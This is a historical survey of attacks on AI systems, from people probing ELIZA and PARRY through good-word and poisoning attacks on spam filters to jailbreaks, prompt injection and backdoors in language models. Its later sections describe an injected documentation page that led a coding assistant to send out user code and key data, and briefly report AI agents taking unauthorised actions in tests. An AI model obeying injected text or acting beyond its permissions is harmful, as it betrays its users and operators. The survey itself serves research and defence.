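# How attacks on AI systems have changed, from ELIZA to generative AI

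## What counts as an attack on an AI system

An attack on an AI system is a deliberate attempt to make the system act against the interests of its operator or users, or to take information from it. Examples include rewording spam to get past a filter and hiding instructions for a chatbot in a web page. Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on systems that learn, and most of the work dates from after 2004. People were testing the limits of scripted chatbots long before that. The best known, ELIZA, imitated a psychotherapist, and Joseph Weizenbaum of MIT described it in 1966. Since then, programs that learn from data have largely replaced hand-written scripts, and since about 2022 the public has had language models that hold conversations and operate other software.

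### Programs that learn

ELIZA was a rule-based program, meaning that its programmer specified in advance the patterns it would look for and the forms its replies would take. A spam filter can work the same way, for example with a rule that blocks every message containing the word "Viagra". To fool such a program, a person has to find a gap in the rules.

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories, such as spam and legitimate mail. Programmers can write one by hand, but they usually build it by machine learning. They collect training data, which consists of examples and, in the commonest case, a label giving the right answer for each. A learning algorithm then searches a large family of possible rules for the one that makes the smallest total error on those examples. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006), in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, write the search as

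f* = argmin Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here xᵢ is an example, yᵢ is its label, f is a candidate rule, and the loss ℓ measures how wrong the rule's answer is. The rule with the lowest sum is f*. In practice, the search sets the model's parameters, the numbers it uses to turn an input into an answer. In a simple spam filter, a parameter might be the weight attached to one word. A large language model, which writes text by predicting one small piece after another, has billions of parameters. A query is an input that someone submits to the finished model to get an answer.

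Keeping errors low on old examples is a sound plan only if new inputs resemble the old ones. Statisticians call this assumption stationarity, and attackers have good reason to break it. Spammers, for example, write new messages with the current filter in mind. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010), in *The security of machine learning*, regard learning when this assumption fails as the core of the security problem.

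### Where an attacker can act

The input is the easiest point for an attacker to reach, since anyone can send an email, for example. In evasion, the attacker changes an input so that a finished system misjudges it. If the system is a trained model, the altered input is called an adversarial example.

In a poisoning attack, an attacker changes what a system learns by tampering with its training data. This can happen in practice because many spam filters retrain on the mail they receive, and the makers of language models gather text from the open web. Some publishers distribute a dataset as a list of web addresses, and an attacker may be able to buy a few of the listed domains and replace their content. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) describe this risk in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the taxonomy of attacks that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published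 in March 2025.

An outsider can also attack a system through its answers, by sending many queries and recording the replies to learn about the model or the data behind it. Finally, an attack can target the people who trust the output. A wrong answer usually does harm only when a person or another program acts on it, and a forged voice or picture can deceive someone who has never used the system that made it.

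Breaking into the computers around a model is different from attacking the model itself. In their 2006 paper, Barreno and colleagues reserved "attack" for attempts on the learning system and used "intrusion" for attempts on the computers it protects. If a worm gets past a detector, its entry is the intrusion, and the trick that made the detector let it through is the attack. Vassilev and colleagues likewise leave assaults on the platforms that run AI systems to ordinary computer security.

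### Goals, knowledge and capability

A threat model describes what an attacker wants, knows and can change. Most later work builds on the threat model in the 2006 paper, which sorts attacks by whether the attacker influences training or only probes the finished system, what kind of security failure follows, and whether the attacker cares about one particular input or any input that works. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017), a review of the field, reorganized this scheme around the attacker's goal, knowledge and capability, and covered knowledge in much more detail.

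The attacker's goal may be to violate integrity, availability or privacy. One spam filter can illustrate all of them.

An integrity violation lets something harmful through while the system otherwise works normally. A spammer can do this by evasion, swapping common spam words for rarer synonyms. A spammer can also poison the filter's training data, as in an example from Barreno and colleagues' 2010 paper. Before sending the pitch "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!", the spammer sends the harmless message "Watch what you buy now! Do you really want it?" Both contain the same nine words, so a filter that notes only which words occur cannot tell them apart. If the filter retrains on the harmless message as legitimate mail, the pitch may later get through. The spammer has to get the harmless message into the retraining data in time, and words with a very strong link to spam are harder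 to make look legitimate this way.

An attack on availability makes the system useless to the people it serves. For example, an attacker can fill obvious spam with ordinary words, so that after retraining, a spam filter associates those words with spam and starts to block real correspondence. Huang, Joseph and colleagues suggest two motives in *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2011), an earlier paper with the same title as NIST's taxonomy. A spammer may want exasperated users to switch the filter off and see the advertisements, or a dishonest trader may want the filter to block a competitor's orders.

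Huang and colleagues added privacy to the 2006 scheme to cover attackers who use a filter's responses to infer confidential information from its training data. Suppose a company trains its filter on staff email. An outsider who can find out which messages arrive sends several that are identical except that each mentions a different possible project name. If only one gets through, that name probably occurs in the company's legitimate mail. The outsider has learned something the company wanted to keep secret, without delivering advertising or blocking legitimate mail.

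Attacks differ in how much the attacker knows, from white-box attacks, in which the attacker can see inside the model, to black-box attacks, in which the attacker sees only its answers. Biggio and Roli divide this knowledge into four parts: the training data D, the features X that the system measures, the learning algorithm f and the trained parameters w. A white-box attacker has all four. In the usual grey-box case, the attacker knows X and f, collects similar data, and trains a substitute model on it. The attacker then builds the attack against the substitute and tries it on the real target. Researchers call it transfer when an attack built against one model works on another.

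Biggio and Roli object to papers that describe black-box attackers as having no knowledge at all. Anyone who attacks a malware detector knows at least that it detects malware, and needs some idea of what it measures. If the detector monitors what a program does when it runs, adding code that never runs won't affect the result. Attackers of image classifiers start out knowing more, because the features are simply the pixels.

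How much an experiment proves depends on these distinctions. A white-box test shows the worst that could happen, which designers need to know, but its success does not prove that a criminal could do the same to a commercial product whose parameters are secret. Vassilev and colleagues consider black-box attacks the most practical because such attacks need only the interface that every customer uses.

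An attacker's capability depends mainly on whether they can alter the training data or only the inputs to a finished system. It also depends on what limits those alterations. Disguised malware must still run, and a spam message must stay readable to sell anything. Sometimes the attacker can add training examples but cannot choose their labels, for instance where staff label the data carefully by hand.

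### What generative AI added

The 2006 scheme covered systems that sort inputs into categories. Vassilev and colleagues call these and similar systems predictive AI, and separately treat generative AI, which produces text, images or other content. They keep integrity, availability and privacy as goals for both. For generative systems they add a fourth, misuse enablement, in which the attacker tries to get around the owner's restrictions on the system's output. The best-known method is the jailbreak, a user input that makes a language model produce what it was trained to refuse. Spam filters did not need this category because they cannot produce dangerous instructions.

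They also add a capability they call resource control, the power to change documents or web pages that the system will read while it works. This matters because the operator's instructions, the user's request and any documents that the software fetches all reach a language model through the same channel, with no reliable barrier between instructions and data. Vassilev and colleagues compare this to SQL injection, a decades-old attack in which a person types database commands into a form meant for, say, a name. The equivalent for language models is prompt injection, in which a model follows text from an outsider as if its operator or user had written it. Help Net Security's *Prompt injection tags along as GenAI enters daily government use* (2026) gives an example from a report by the Center for Internet Security, a US non-profit. In a demonstration, a coding assistant read a documentation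 page with hidden instructions and sent pieces of the user's code and data about a cloud access key to an outside address.

The term "prompt injection" does not have a settled meaning. NIST and the Center for Internet Security both call cases like the documentation page indirect prompt injection, and use direct prompt injection for cases where users themselves type text that overrides the operator's instructions. The narrower sense, which covers only attacks by outsiders, is useful because it makes clear who the attacker is, since the user is the attacker in a jailbreak but was the victim in the documentation page case.

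Two further features of generative AI increase the damage an attack can do. One is the agent, a language model connected to software that carries out actions, such as browsing or running code, and returns the results to the model. An attacker who hijacks an agent can use its permissions. The other is that many companies build on a few large models from outside suppliers. A supplier's model may carry a backdoor, a behaviour planted in training that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. Vassilev and colleagues cite experiments in which backdoors survived further training by the customer.

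The categories are still changing. In January 2024, NIST divided attacks into evasion, poisoning, privacy and "abuse" attacks. An abuse attack plants false information in a source that an AI system then absorbs. In March 2025, NIST classed much of what it had called abuse as indirect prompt injection.

### Attack, misuse and accident

If a spam filter blocks a hospital's appointment letters because its training data contained few letters like them, that is an accident. It is an attack if someone poisoned the training data to make the filter block them. Misuse is using a system that works as built to harm someone else, as when a swindler gets a language model to write a thousand convincing hospital letters.

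In *AI Incident Management*, NIST staff members Raunak and Cihon (2026) similarly separate "AI under attack", where the system is the target, from "misuse or malfunction", where it is the source of the harm. The agency's planned guidance may follow the same division, with one part on cybersecurity incidents and possibly another on misuse and malfunction, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. For a history of attacks, it makes sense to separate misuse from malfunction as well, because only misuse has a culprit.

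Intent is sometimes the only difference between an attack and an accidental failure. NIST's examples of evasion include markings on a stop sign that cause a self-driving car to misread it as a speed limit sign. A vandal who didn't intend to affect cars could leave the same marks and cause the same failure.

Other cases are only partly attacks. A jailbreak is an attack on the model, but any harm the user then does with the output is misuse. Raunak and Cihon class model theft as an attack, but they class distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of another, as misuse when the aim is a copy without safeguards. Bias is also hard to classify. In-Q-Tel (2026), an investment firm that serves US intelligence agencies, lists discrimination among unintentional failures, while MITRE's *SAFE-AI Full Report* counts "exploiting model biases" as an attack. Both classifications are right, because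 a bias can arise unintentionally and an attacker can then exploit it on purpose.

Agents have made distinguishing attacks from accidents a practical concern. In October 2026, NIST and two US security agencies defined a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that breach its operator's policies or controls. As The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains, actions that result from prompt injection or a deliberate backdoor count as instructed, so they fall outside the definition. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by an executive of the security company Mitiga, counts roughly 30 disclosures, made by four AI companies between July and October 2026, of agents acting without authorisation in training or tests. In some of these cases, a misunderstanding with an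 evaluation partner had left Anthropic's test machines on the live internet, while the models' instructions described an offline simulation. Outside systems were harmed although no adversary had tampered with the models. The executive objects that the official definition leaves out hijacked agents, whose victims need help just as much. That is a fair point about who gets help, but the distinction is still useful for tracing causes, because a hijacked agent calls for defences against outsiders, while an agent that strays by itself calls for different training or tighter limits.

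### The kinds of attack by date

Older kinds of attack persisted as new ones appeared. The 2025 taxonomy lists evasion and poisoning alongside prompt injection, and some jailbreaks use search methods first developed against classifiers. The dates below mark early research or public cases, and several are debatable. For example, the Center for Internet Security traces prompt injection to 2013, but attacks on large language models under that name began in 2022.

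| Kind of attack or misuse | Early date | Early case |
|---|---|---|
| Probing scripted chatbots | From 1966 | People test the limits of ELIZA and its successors |
| Evasion of spam filters | 2004 | Small changes to messages trick simple learned filters, in what Biggio and Roli take to be the field's first work |
| Poisoning | 2006 | Researchers mislead software that learns to recognise computer worms, and in 2008 a spam filter, by the dating of Vassilev and colleagues |
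| Evasion of deep image classifiers | 2014 | Changes too slight for people to notice cause wrong labels |
| Copying models through queries | 2016 | Researchers rebuild models offered by online services |
| Exploiting known biases | No agreed first case | MITRE lists it among current attacks |
| Misuse of generative AI | 2017 | Face-swapped "deepfake" videos spread online |
| Jailbreaks and prompt injection | 2022 | Users and outsiders override the instructions of language models |
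| Prompt injection against agents | 2025 | An update to Amazon's Q coding tool carries a prompt to delete files and cloud data, as Help Net Security reported |

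## Early chatbots and the people who probed them, 1966 to 2005

ELIZA ran on an IBM 7094, a mainframe at MIT that many people used at once through electric typewriters. A user typed a sentence and pressed the carriage return twice, and the program typed its reply on the same typewriter. The replies depended on a script, a file of rules kept separate from the program. The best-known script, DOCTOR, imitated a psychotherapist in the style of Carl Rogers, who encouraged patients to talk by reflecting their remarks back to them. Weizenbaum (1966) explained the method in *ELIZA* and printed the whole script because he wanted readers to stop finding the program magical.

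### How ELIZA produced a reply

The program scans the sentence from left to right and looks up each word in a dictionary of keywords. The largest dictionary anyone had tried by 1966 held about 50. Keywords can have a rank, and the program works on the highest-ranked one it finds. In "I know everybody laughed at me", both "I" and "everybody" are keywords. Weizenbaum ranked "everybody" higher because people who use the word often have one person in mind, so the program can answer "Who in particular are you thinking of".

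Each keyword has a list of decomposition rules, which are templates for cutting a sentence into parts. Each decomposition rule has its own list of reassembly rules, which build a reply from those parts. Weizenbaum's example is the sentence "It seems that you hate me" and the template (0 YOU 0 ME), in which 0 stands for any number of words. The template divides the sentence like this:

| Part 1 | Part 2 | Part 3 | Part 4 |
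|---|---|---|---|
| It seems that | you | hate | me |

The reassembly rule is (WHAT MAKES YOU THINK I 3 YOU). The program replaces the 3 with the third part of the user's sentence, "hate", and prints "What makes you think I hate you". If a template doesn't fit, the program tries the next one on the keyword's list. It also uses the reassembly rules in turn, so a user who repeats a sentence usually gets a different reply.

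Weizenbaum simplified this example slightly. With the DOCTOR script he published, the program swaps the pronouns during the scan, so the sentence has already become "It seems that I hate you" when the program tries the templates. The matching template is (0 I 0 YOU), and the first reply on its list is "Why do you think I hate you".

If the sentence contains no keyword, the program prints a fallback remark such as "Please go on". It also stores some of the user's remarks that contain "my", and sometimes uses one of these instead. In the paper's sample conversation, the user types only "Bullies", and the program prints a question about whether that has anything to do with her boyfriend making her come there. The program produces this reply, which looks perceptive, by retrieving the oldest remark in its store.

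None of these steps depends on what the words mean, so a user can expose the trick by typing a clause where the script expects a noun. In *ELIZA Reanimated*, Lane, Hay and colleagues (2025) restored the original program and typed "your foot itches". The program replied "WHY ARE YOU CONCERNED OVER MY FOOT ITCHES". One reply to "your spoon is too big" was "WHAT ABOUT YOUR OWN SPOON IS TOO BIG".

### What an exploit could have been

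A silly reply from ELIZA did its operator no harm. The program had no confidential records to leak and controlled no other software. A user could have done damage only by crashing it or changing what it told other people, and the restoration gives some idea of whether either was possible.

Jeff Shrager, a historian of ELIZA, and the MIT archivist Myles Crowley found a printout of the code among Weizenbaum's papers in 2021. Lane and colleagues got it running in December 2024 on software that imitates the IBM 7094. They discovered that input containing a number, such as "you are 999 today", can crash it. ELIZA's list-handling software treats the number as a memory address and reads from an arbitrary place in memory. This is an ordinary programming error and has little in common with an adversarial example.

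Another fault occurred with the sentence "He says I'm depressed much of the time", which produced garbled text and was sometimes followed by a crash a few turns later. This happened because the restorers were using the script from the 1966 paper, which relies on a type of rule that the code in the printout lacks. Since the printout differs from the version in the paper, neither fault necessarily affected the program that Weizenbaum described.

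Users could edit the script from inside a conversation. In the restored version, typing "+" brings up "PLEASE INSTRUCT ME", after which the user can add rules, replace replies or change a keyword's rank. Typing "*" lets the user add a rule without leaving the conversation. In one session, Lane and colleagues taught the program to answer "hi" with a greeting, then changed the greeting to a farewell. When they typed "hi to the cats of the world", it answered "GOODBYE TO THE CATS OF THE WORLD". A user could also save the altered script to disk. According to the 1966 paper, users instead edited the script by typing "EDIT", which opened MIT's general text editor.

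Users therefore typed both conversation and commands on the same typewriter, much as instructions and data share one channel in a language model. Someone who typed "+" was using a feature as intended. Weizenbaum wanted users to improve the program, and named it after Eliza Doolittle, the flower seller in *Pygmalion* who learns to speak like a lady. Other people would encounter the new rules only if they loaded the saved script, so it would be hindsight to call this an early form of prompt injection. There is no record of a malicious attack on ELIZA by this or any other route.

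### Programs that fooled people

In this period it was mostly programs that deceived people. *ELIZA Reinterpreted* (Shrager, 2024) quotes a 1962 magazine article in which Weizenbaum, who had not yet written ELIZA, said that anyone who writes an "artificially intelligent" program sets out to fool observers. He proposed measuring the programmer's success by the percentage of observers fooled, multiplied by the time they took to catch on.

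The role of therapist suited this purpose. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the psychiatrist says "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes the psychiatrist has a reason for asking, and doesn't suspect ignorance. Weizenbaum reported that some people were very hard to convince that ELIZA was not human. He saw "a certain danger" in how easily ELIZA gave an illusion of understanding, and perhaps of sound judgement. His concern extended beyond chatbots, since people were increasingly basing important decisions on what computers printed.

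The tendency to credit a program with understanding because it can hold a conversation is now called the ELIZA effect. The usual example is a story Weizenbaum told in 1967 about his secretary, reproduced on the web page *Weizenbaum's Secretary*. She had watched him work on the program for a long time and knew it was a machine. When she asked to try it, she typed a few sentences and then asked him to leave the room. According to IEEE Spectrum, other users also confided in the program, even after Weizenbaum had explained how it worked. He later wrote that short exposure to it could induce "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people".

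The secretary's request is weak evidence of delusion, because she may simply not have wanted her employer to read what she was typing. Shrager also doubts that ELIZA's users were making an abnormal error. He argues that people supply meaning in every conversation, and that their mistakes in doing so are common and usually easy to correct. In Shrager's view, Weizenbaum built ELIZA to study this process, and outlined possible experiments but never ran them.

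Kenneth Colby, a psychiatrist at Stanford, ran experiments with PARRY, his program from the early 1970s that imitated a paranoid patient. The draft chapter *Validation* (Colby, 1973) describes how eight psychiatrists each interviewed two "patients" by teletype, one of them PARRY and the other a hospital patient diagnosed with paranoia. Colby's team told the psychiatrists only afterwards that one of the two might have been a computer model. The interviewers rated the paranoia in each reply from 0 to 9, and 33 other psychiatrists did the same from transcripts. Leaving out ties, 15 of 35 judges rated PARRY the more paranoid. That is consistent with no difference between program and patient, but with so few judges the true share could have been from 27% to 59%.

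PARRY's role as a paranoid patient helped to hide its mistakes, as the role of therapist had done for ELIZA. When PARRY gave an irrelevant answer about gangsters, one interviewer suggested that the patient had become too defensive to answer directly.

Colby then mailed pairs of transcripts to new groups of judges and asked which interview was with the machine. He repeated the test with a version of PARRY that chose its replies at random.

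| Judges who replied | Program in the transcripts | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| 41 psychiatrists | PARRY | 21 (51%) |
| 67 computer scientists | PARRY | 32 (48%) |
| 69 psychiatrists | Random version of PARRY | 34 (49%) |

All three groups did about as well as chance. Colby concluded from the third result that the test was weak, though people sometimes cite the first two as a success for PARRY. Psychiatrists who rated particular traits did notice differences. They scored PARRY higher than the real patients for failing to understand language, and the random version higher still.

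The judges in the postal tests also could not probe the program, since they were reading other people's interviews. Even in the original interviews, an assistant, Sylvia Weber, corrected the spelling of the questions before PARRY received them, because the program was very sensitive to small errors. Without her, an interviewer could probably have exposed PARRY by misspelling a few words. Spammers later used misspellings to get past filters that looked for exact words, so PARRY's weakness is a forerunner of evasion, although nobody seems to have exploited it at the time. People can now try misspelling words to PARRY themselves. Shrager (2026) reports in *PARRY Parries Again* that enthusiasts got the program running in April 2026 and relayed a conversation between it and the original ELIZA.

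### A chatbot that answered strangers

Programmers soon wrote their own versions of ELIZA. One spread among universities over the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, and a magazine printed another in 1977 for home computer owners to type in. Mark Humphrys, a student at University College Dublin, wrote a version in 1987 that insulted its users and asked about their sex lives. As Humphrys (2008) recounts in *How my program passed the Turing Test*, he connected it to the university network BITNET in February 1989. Under the name MGonz, it answered his chat messages while he was logged out.

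On 2 May 1989, someone at Drake University in Iowa sent Humphrys a message and argued with MGonz for an hour and a half. The stranger boasted about his sex life and partly retracted the boast when the program pressed him. He complained that the replies were repetitive and sounded like a robot, but he attributed the repetition to stock phrases stored on Humphrys's keyboard. Some of the most convincing replies were accidents. MGonz first asked about sex because "there" was on its list of sexual words, and it remarked that Paris was a beautiful city because "new" was on its list of holiday words.

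Humphrys attributes the deception to surprise and to the insults, which made the stranger too angry to think clearly. Friends who knew about the program quickly got bored. Other people who came across it without warning backed off at once, so the Drake conversation shows that such a deception was possible but not that it was common. Jake Kaufman's later chatbot, Jenny18, deceived more people. In 2001 and 2002 it posed in chat rooms as a young woman looking for sexual conversation, and men confided in it and begged for a phone call.

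These programs are ancestors of the chatbots that swindlers now use. Humphrys, who had no plan to steal anything, found that a simple program could keep a stranger engaged if the stranger didn't expect a machine and was emotionally involved. Using such a program to defraud someone would be misuse of the program rather than an attack on it.

MGonz also had a security problem that programmers still face. For each message, Humphrys's software pasted the stranger's words into a Lisp program, then ran it. Some characters would have crashed Lisp, so he wrote a function to remove them. He also cut each message to 50 characters, because a longer line could lose its closing brackets. SQL injection, to which Vassilev and colleagues compare prompt injection, exploits the same difficulty of keeping a user's text separate from the code around it. MGonz's problem is a real forerunner of these attacks,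 although Humphrys was guarding against crashes and mentions no attempt to take over the program.

Such an attempt could have done serious damage. The software that ran MGonz had all of Humphrys's permissions, so it could delete his files. It also carried out operating-system commands that he sent from his account on another computer. He had given MGonz a list of staff to ignore so that they would not discover the program, but a missing space in the list caused it to answer one of them.

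### Jabberwacky and its users

Rollo Carpenter's Jabberwacky, which went online in 1997, learned from the people who talked to it. It stored what they typed and chose its replies by comparing the current conversation with earlier ones. It often claimed to be human because most of its users had done so. In 1966, Weizenbaum had hoped for a program that would talk to many people and learn something from each of them.

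De Angeli and Carpenter's *Stupid computer!* (2005) examined what users had typed on 22 November 2004. They selected all 103 conversations in which the user typed more than 20 messages and a random selection of shorter ones, 146 in total, then discarded ten that were mainly in other languages. Fourteen of the remaining 136 were chiefly about hard-core sex and pornography, which is about 10%, though the paper gives 11%. The share among all visitors may have differed, because the sample favoured long conversations.

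The study also counted common word stems (roots such as "love" in "loved" and "loving") and found that about a tenth of them were abusive. Tysome (2006), in *Rude awakening for art of artificial intelligence*, reported this as a tenth of all words used, which is a different measure. Users called the program stupid, and often called it a liar when its answers changed during a conversation.

De Angeli and Carpenter suggest that users saw themselves as masters and the program as a slave, and that they abused it to set themselves apart from a machine. This is an interpretation of the logs, as the researchers did not interview the users. Some of the odd input looks more like testing. They suggest, for instance, that users may have typed non-words such as "cthulhu" to see what the program could do.

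The sexual conversations can hardly be called early jailbreaks, because Jabberwacky had no knowledge of the subject to withhold. When one user proposed sex, it asked if they wanted to debate it philosophically.

The connection with poisoning is much closer. Jabberwacky could repeat to one user what it had learned from another, so abusive users could have changed how it spoke to everyone else. Filtering removed most of the obscenity, which limited the damage. The study does not show that users swore at Jabberwacky to corrupt it, but in 2016 users did corrupt Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from people on Twitter.

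## Getting spam past filters that learn

Spammers could make money by misleading email filters, whereas Jabberwacky's users gained little by misleading it. By the early 2000s, many filters learned from examples which words were typical of spam, and spammers were changing their messages in response.

### How a naive Bayes filter scores a message

The most popular of these filters used a method called naive Bayes, which starts from Bayes' rule. Under this rule, the probability that a message is spam, given its words, is proportional to the share of all mail that is spam multiplied by the probability of finding those words in a spam message. Dividing this product by the corresponding product for legitimate mail gives the odds that the message is spam.

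The filter then assumes that, within spam and within legitimate mail, each word occurs independently of the others. This assumption is the naive part, since "credit" and "card" plainly go together. It is useful because the filter can multiply one probability per word and never has to estimate how often whole combinations occur. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into a sum:

log odds of spam = log [P(spam) / P(legitimate)] + Σ log [P(wordᵢ | spam) / P(wordᵢ | legitimate)]

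Each term after the Σ is the weight of one word. Words more common in spam have positive weights, and words more common in legitimate mail have negative ones. The filter blocks the message if the total exceeds a threshold.

Suppose half of all mail is spam, so the first term is zero, and the threshold is also zero. A message contains two spam words with weights of +3 and +2. If the weights use natural logarithms, the first word is about 20 times as common in spam as in legitimate mail, and the second about 7 times. The message scores 5, so the filter blocks it. The spammer then adds words with a weight of −0.5 each, which are only about 1.6 times as common in legitimate mail as in spam. Ten of them cancel out the two spam words, and an eleventh lowers the score to −0.5, so the message gets through with its sales pitch unchanged.

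The trick works because the filter weighs each word separately, so a list of unrelated words counts as much as a real letter. The number of good words needed also depends on the threshold. An operator who wants to lose less legitimate mail might block only messages that score above 2, and then seven good words would be enough.

Androutsopoulos, Koutsias and colleagues had already concluded in *An Evaluation of Naive Bayesian Anti-Spam Filtering* (2000) that a naive Bayesian filter needed additional safety nets to be viable in practice.

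### Guessing which words are good

Many spammers tried to hide words that filters associated with spam by writing "vi@gra", putting spaces inside words or breaking them up with invisible formatting. These tricks often backfired, because legitimate mail hardly ever contains "vi@gra", and a filter that retrains soon gives it a high weight as a sign of spam. Adding innocent words, which researchers call a good-word attack, doesn't give the filter such an obvious sign to learn.

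Companies disagreed about whether Bayesian poisoning worked. In *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?*, Graham-Cumming (2006) observed that two sellers of other kinds of filter said it did, while a seller of a Bayesian filter said it had little effect. Paul Graham, a programmer who had done much to popularise Bayesian filtering, argued in 2002 that spammers had no way of knowing the most innocent words, because they were different for every recipient. They were the names of a person's friends and the terms used in that person's work.

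In 2004, Graham-Cumming tested whether added words could get spam past POPFile, a Bayesian filter. (The "poisoning" in his title includes what this history calls evasion.) He tried a passive attack, in which the spammer gets no feedback, by adding random words to a short spam message. Only 0.04% of the altered copies got through. He also tried an active attack, in which the spammer learns which messages arrived. Each copy carried a web bug, a remote image that loads when someone opens the message and alerts the sender. Graham-Cumming used these alerts to train a second Bayesian filter on the added words. After sending 10,000 messages to one user, he had found a small set of words that would get the spam through.

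He considered the active attack impractical, and an email program can stop it by not loading remote images. Wittel and Wu (2004) pointed out in *On Attacking Statistical Spam Filters* that the effort might be worthwhile against a large group of people who share one filter.

Wittel and Wu also tested whether common English words would disguise spam better than random dictionary words. They took a four-line advertisement for spyware removal and added between 10 and 400 words of one kind or the other, making 1,000 versions at each length. CRM114, one of the two filters they tested, caught every version. The other, SpamBayes, could also label a message "unsure". With 50 common words added, it labelled 984 of the 1,000 messages unsure and passed none as legitimate. With 100 common words, it passed 943. Dictionary words were much less effective, and adding 200 of them got only 269 messages through.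 Training SpamBayes on the original advertisement reduced the 943 to 735.

Graham-Cumming reported a criticism of this experiment. The test emails had very little header information, such as a message's sender and route, and most Bayesian filters rely heavily on headers, so SpamBayes had less evidence than it would have had in practice. All the messages were also versions of a single short advertisement, so the result shows that common words could get spam past SpamBayes in some conditions, but not how much ordinary spam they would have got through.

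### Half of the blocked spam

In 2005, Lowd and Meek reported a much larger test in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*. They trained two filters on 500,000 messages that volunteer Hotmail users had labelled as spam or legitimate. One filter used naive Bayes. The other used maximum entropy, a method that also adds up word weights but chooses them to separate the two classes as well as possible. With both filters set to block 10% of legitimate mail, the maximum entropy filter missed 31% less spam than the naive Bayes filter. Part of that seemingly high 10% came from users' labelling mistakes. In a brief trial at 5%, the filters were easier to attack, as the threshold example above would suggest.

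Lowd and Meek asked how many words spammers would have to add to each message to get half of their blocked spam through. Adding random dictionary words made a message look more like spam. By 2004 most email was spam, and many spammers were already padding their messages with random words, so an unusual word was slightly more likely to come from a spammer. Adding common English words helped, but with most lists of such words, spammers would have had to add more than 1,000 to each message.

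The best passive method was to look for words that are common in ordinary English and rare in spam, which an attacker can do with public collections of text. Lowd and Meek estimated that getting half of the blocked spam past the filter would take 112 words from Reuters news articles against naive Bayes, and 149 words from Usenet, an early system of online discussion groups, against maximum entropy. Their headline result, that 150 words or fewer are enough against either filter, comes from these estimates. However, the Reuters list, which was the best against naive Bayes, was the worst against maximum entropy, where it took 735 words. A spammer with no feedback would not know which list to use.

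An attacker can solve that problem by sending test messages to the filter. The active attack starts with one message that the filter accepts and one that it blocks. The attacker changes the accepted message into the blocked one a word at a time, testing it after each change. Eventually a single word pushes the message over the filter's threshold, so the attacker has a message that is only just spam. The attacker then adds dictionary words to this message one by one, and any word that makes the filter accept it is a good word. A longer version of the search also compares good words with bad ones to find the strongest.

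| Attack | Words needed against naive Bayes (test messages) | Words needed against maximum entropy (test messages) |
|---|---|---|
| Best list made without feedback | 112 (0) | 149 (0) |
| First good words found | 59 (3,083) | 20 (4,262) |
| Strongest good words found | 29 (61,982) | 9 (68,987) |

The more accurate filter was easier to beat once the attacker could send queries, because it relied on a few words with very large weights. When the weights were limited, attackers needed 60% to 100% more words, but the filter was still easier to beat than naive Bayes. Whether the queries are worth sending depends on the target. Lowd and Meek thought 100,000 queries reasonable for getting 10 million emails through, while 10,000 might be too many against a filter that protects 1,000 accounts. In related work, they developed a method for getting a single message past a filter with as few changes as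 possible.

Graham-Cumming wrote that denying spammers feedback trivially defeats an active attack. This is true of a personal filter whose owner blocks web bugs and delivery reports, but much less true of a filter shared by all the customers of a large email service, because a spammer may be able to open an account there and see which test messages reach the inbox.

Lowd and Meek considered other defences and rejected most of them. A filter could look for lists of unrelated words, but the spammer could copy paragraphs from the internet that contain the right words, or use a language model to write sentences around them. Giving random wrong answers to confuse the spammer's search would harm ordinary users, and the spammer could get around it by repeating each test and averaging the results.

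Lowd and Meek found only one effective remedy, which was frequent retraining. An attack with the strongest words made the naive Bayes filter block 87% less spam and the maximum entropy filter more than 99% less. They then added 5,000 recent messages, including spam altered by the attack, to the training data and gave them extra weight. Both filters went back to blocking about as much spam as before the attack. But the spam used to test the retrained filters contained words from the same lists as the spam in the retraining data. The experiment therefore shows that a filter can recover from a word list it has seen, but not whether spammers can find new lists faster than operators can retrain. Lowd and Meek wrote that they "assume (and hope!)" that spammers cannot.

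### Filtering as a game

Retraining a filter counters spammers' changes only after they have made them. In *Adversarial Classification* (2004), Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues tried to build a filter that anticipates those changes. They described filtering as a game between the spammer and the filter's operator. The spammer gains if a message gets through but loses something with each change made to it. The operator gains from each correct decision and loses from each mistake, with a heavier loss for blocking legitimate mail than for letting spam through.

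In their model, the spammer knows every word weight in an ordinary naive Bayes filter. For each blocked message, the spammer finds the cheapest set of changes that would get it through, and makes them only if they cost less than the message is worth. The operator knows all this too. When a message x′ arrives, the new filter works out which original messages the spammer would have turned into x′, and adds up their probabilities:

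P_A(x′ | spam) = Σ P(x | spam), over every x that the spammer would send as x′

A message that barely passes the ordinary filter, thanks to a few very innocent words, is suspicious because a spammer would produce just such a message by disguising a blatant advertisement with as little effort as possible.

Dalvi and colleagues tested both filters on messages from a linguistics mailing list, 481 of them spam. The spammer could add up to 20 words, add up to 200 characters or replace up to 20 words with synonyms.

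| Change to the spam | Missed by ordinary naive Bayes | Missed by the new filter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94 of 481 | Not tested |
| Added words | 481 | 93 |
| Added characters | 477 | 94 |
| Synonyms | 408 | 164 |

The new filter did this without blocking more legitimate mail. The ordinary filter blocked two of the 2,412 legitimate messages, while the new one blocked one in the synonym test and none in the other tests.

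These results depend on generous assumptions. The spammer in the model knows the old filter perfectly but doesn't know that the operator has replaced it, so the results don't cover adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence. Lowd and Meek called the assumptions unrealistic and doubted whether the approach would work against "imperfect yet tenacious adversaries". Dalvi and colleagues expected that real players would have only a rough idea of each other's costs.

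In one simulation, spammers and a filter took turns adapting to each other. When the spammers' tactic was to add innocent words to their messages, the game never settled. Once they had used a set of words heavily, the filter learned to associate those words with spam, so the spammers dropped them. The words gradually came to look innocent again, and the spammers went back to them. The filter operator's results alternated between two levels. The simulation was simplified, but it suggests why retraining has to continue indefinitely.

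### Words inside pictures

Spammers could also evade a filter by putting the text of an advertisement in a picture. This technique, called image spam, was widespread between about 2005 and 2007. A person could read the picture as easily as ordinary text, but a filter that counted words had none to count, except when the spammer sometimes added a paragraph of innocent text below the image. The spammer did not need to know any of the filter's weights.

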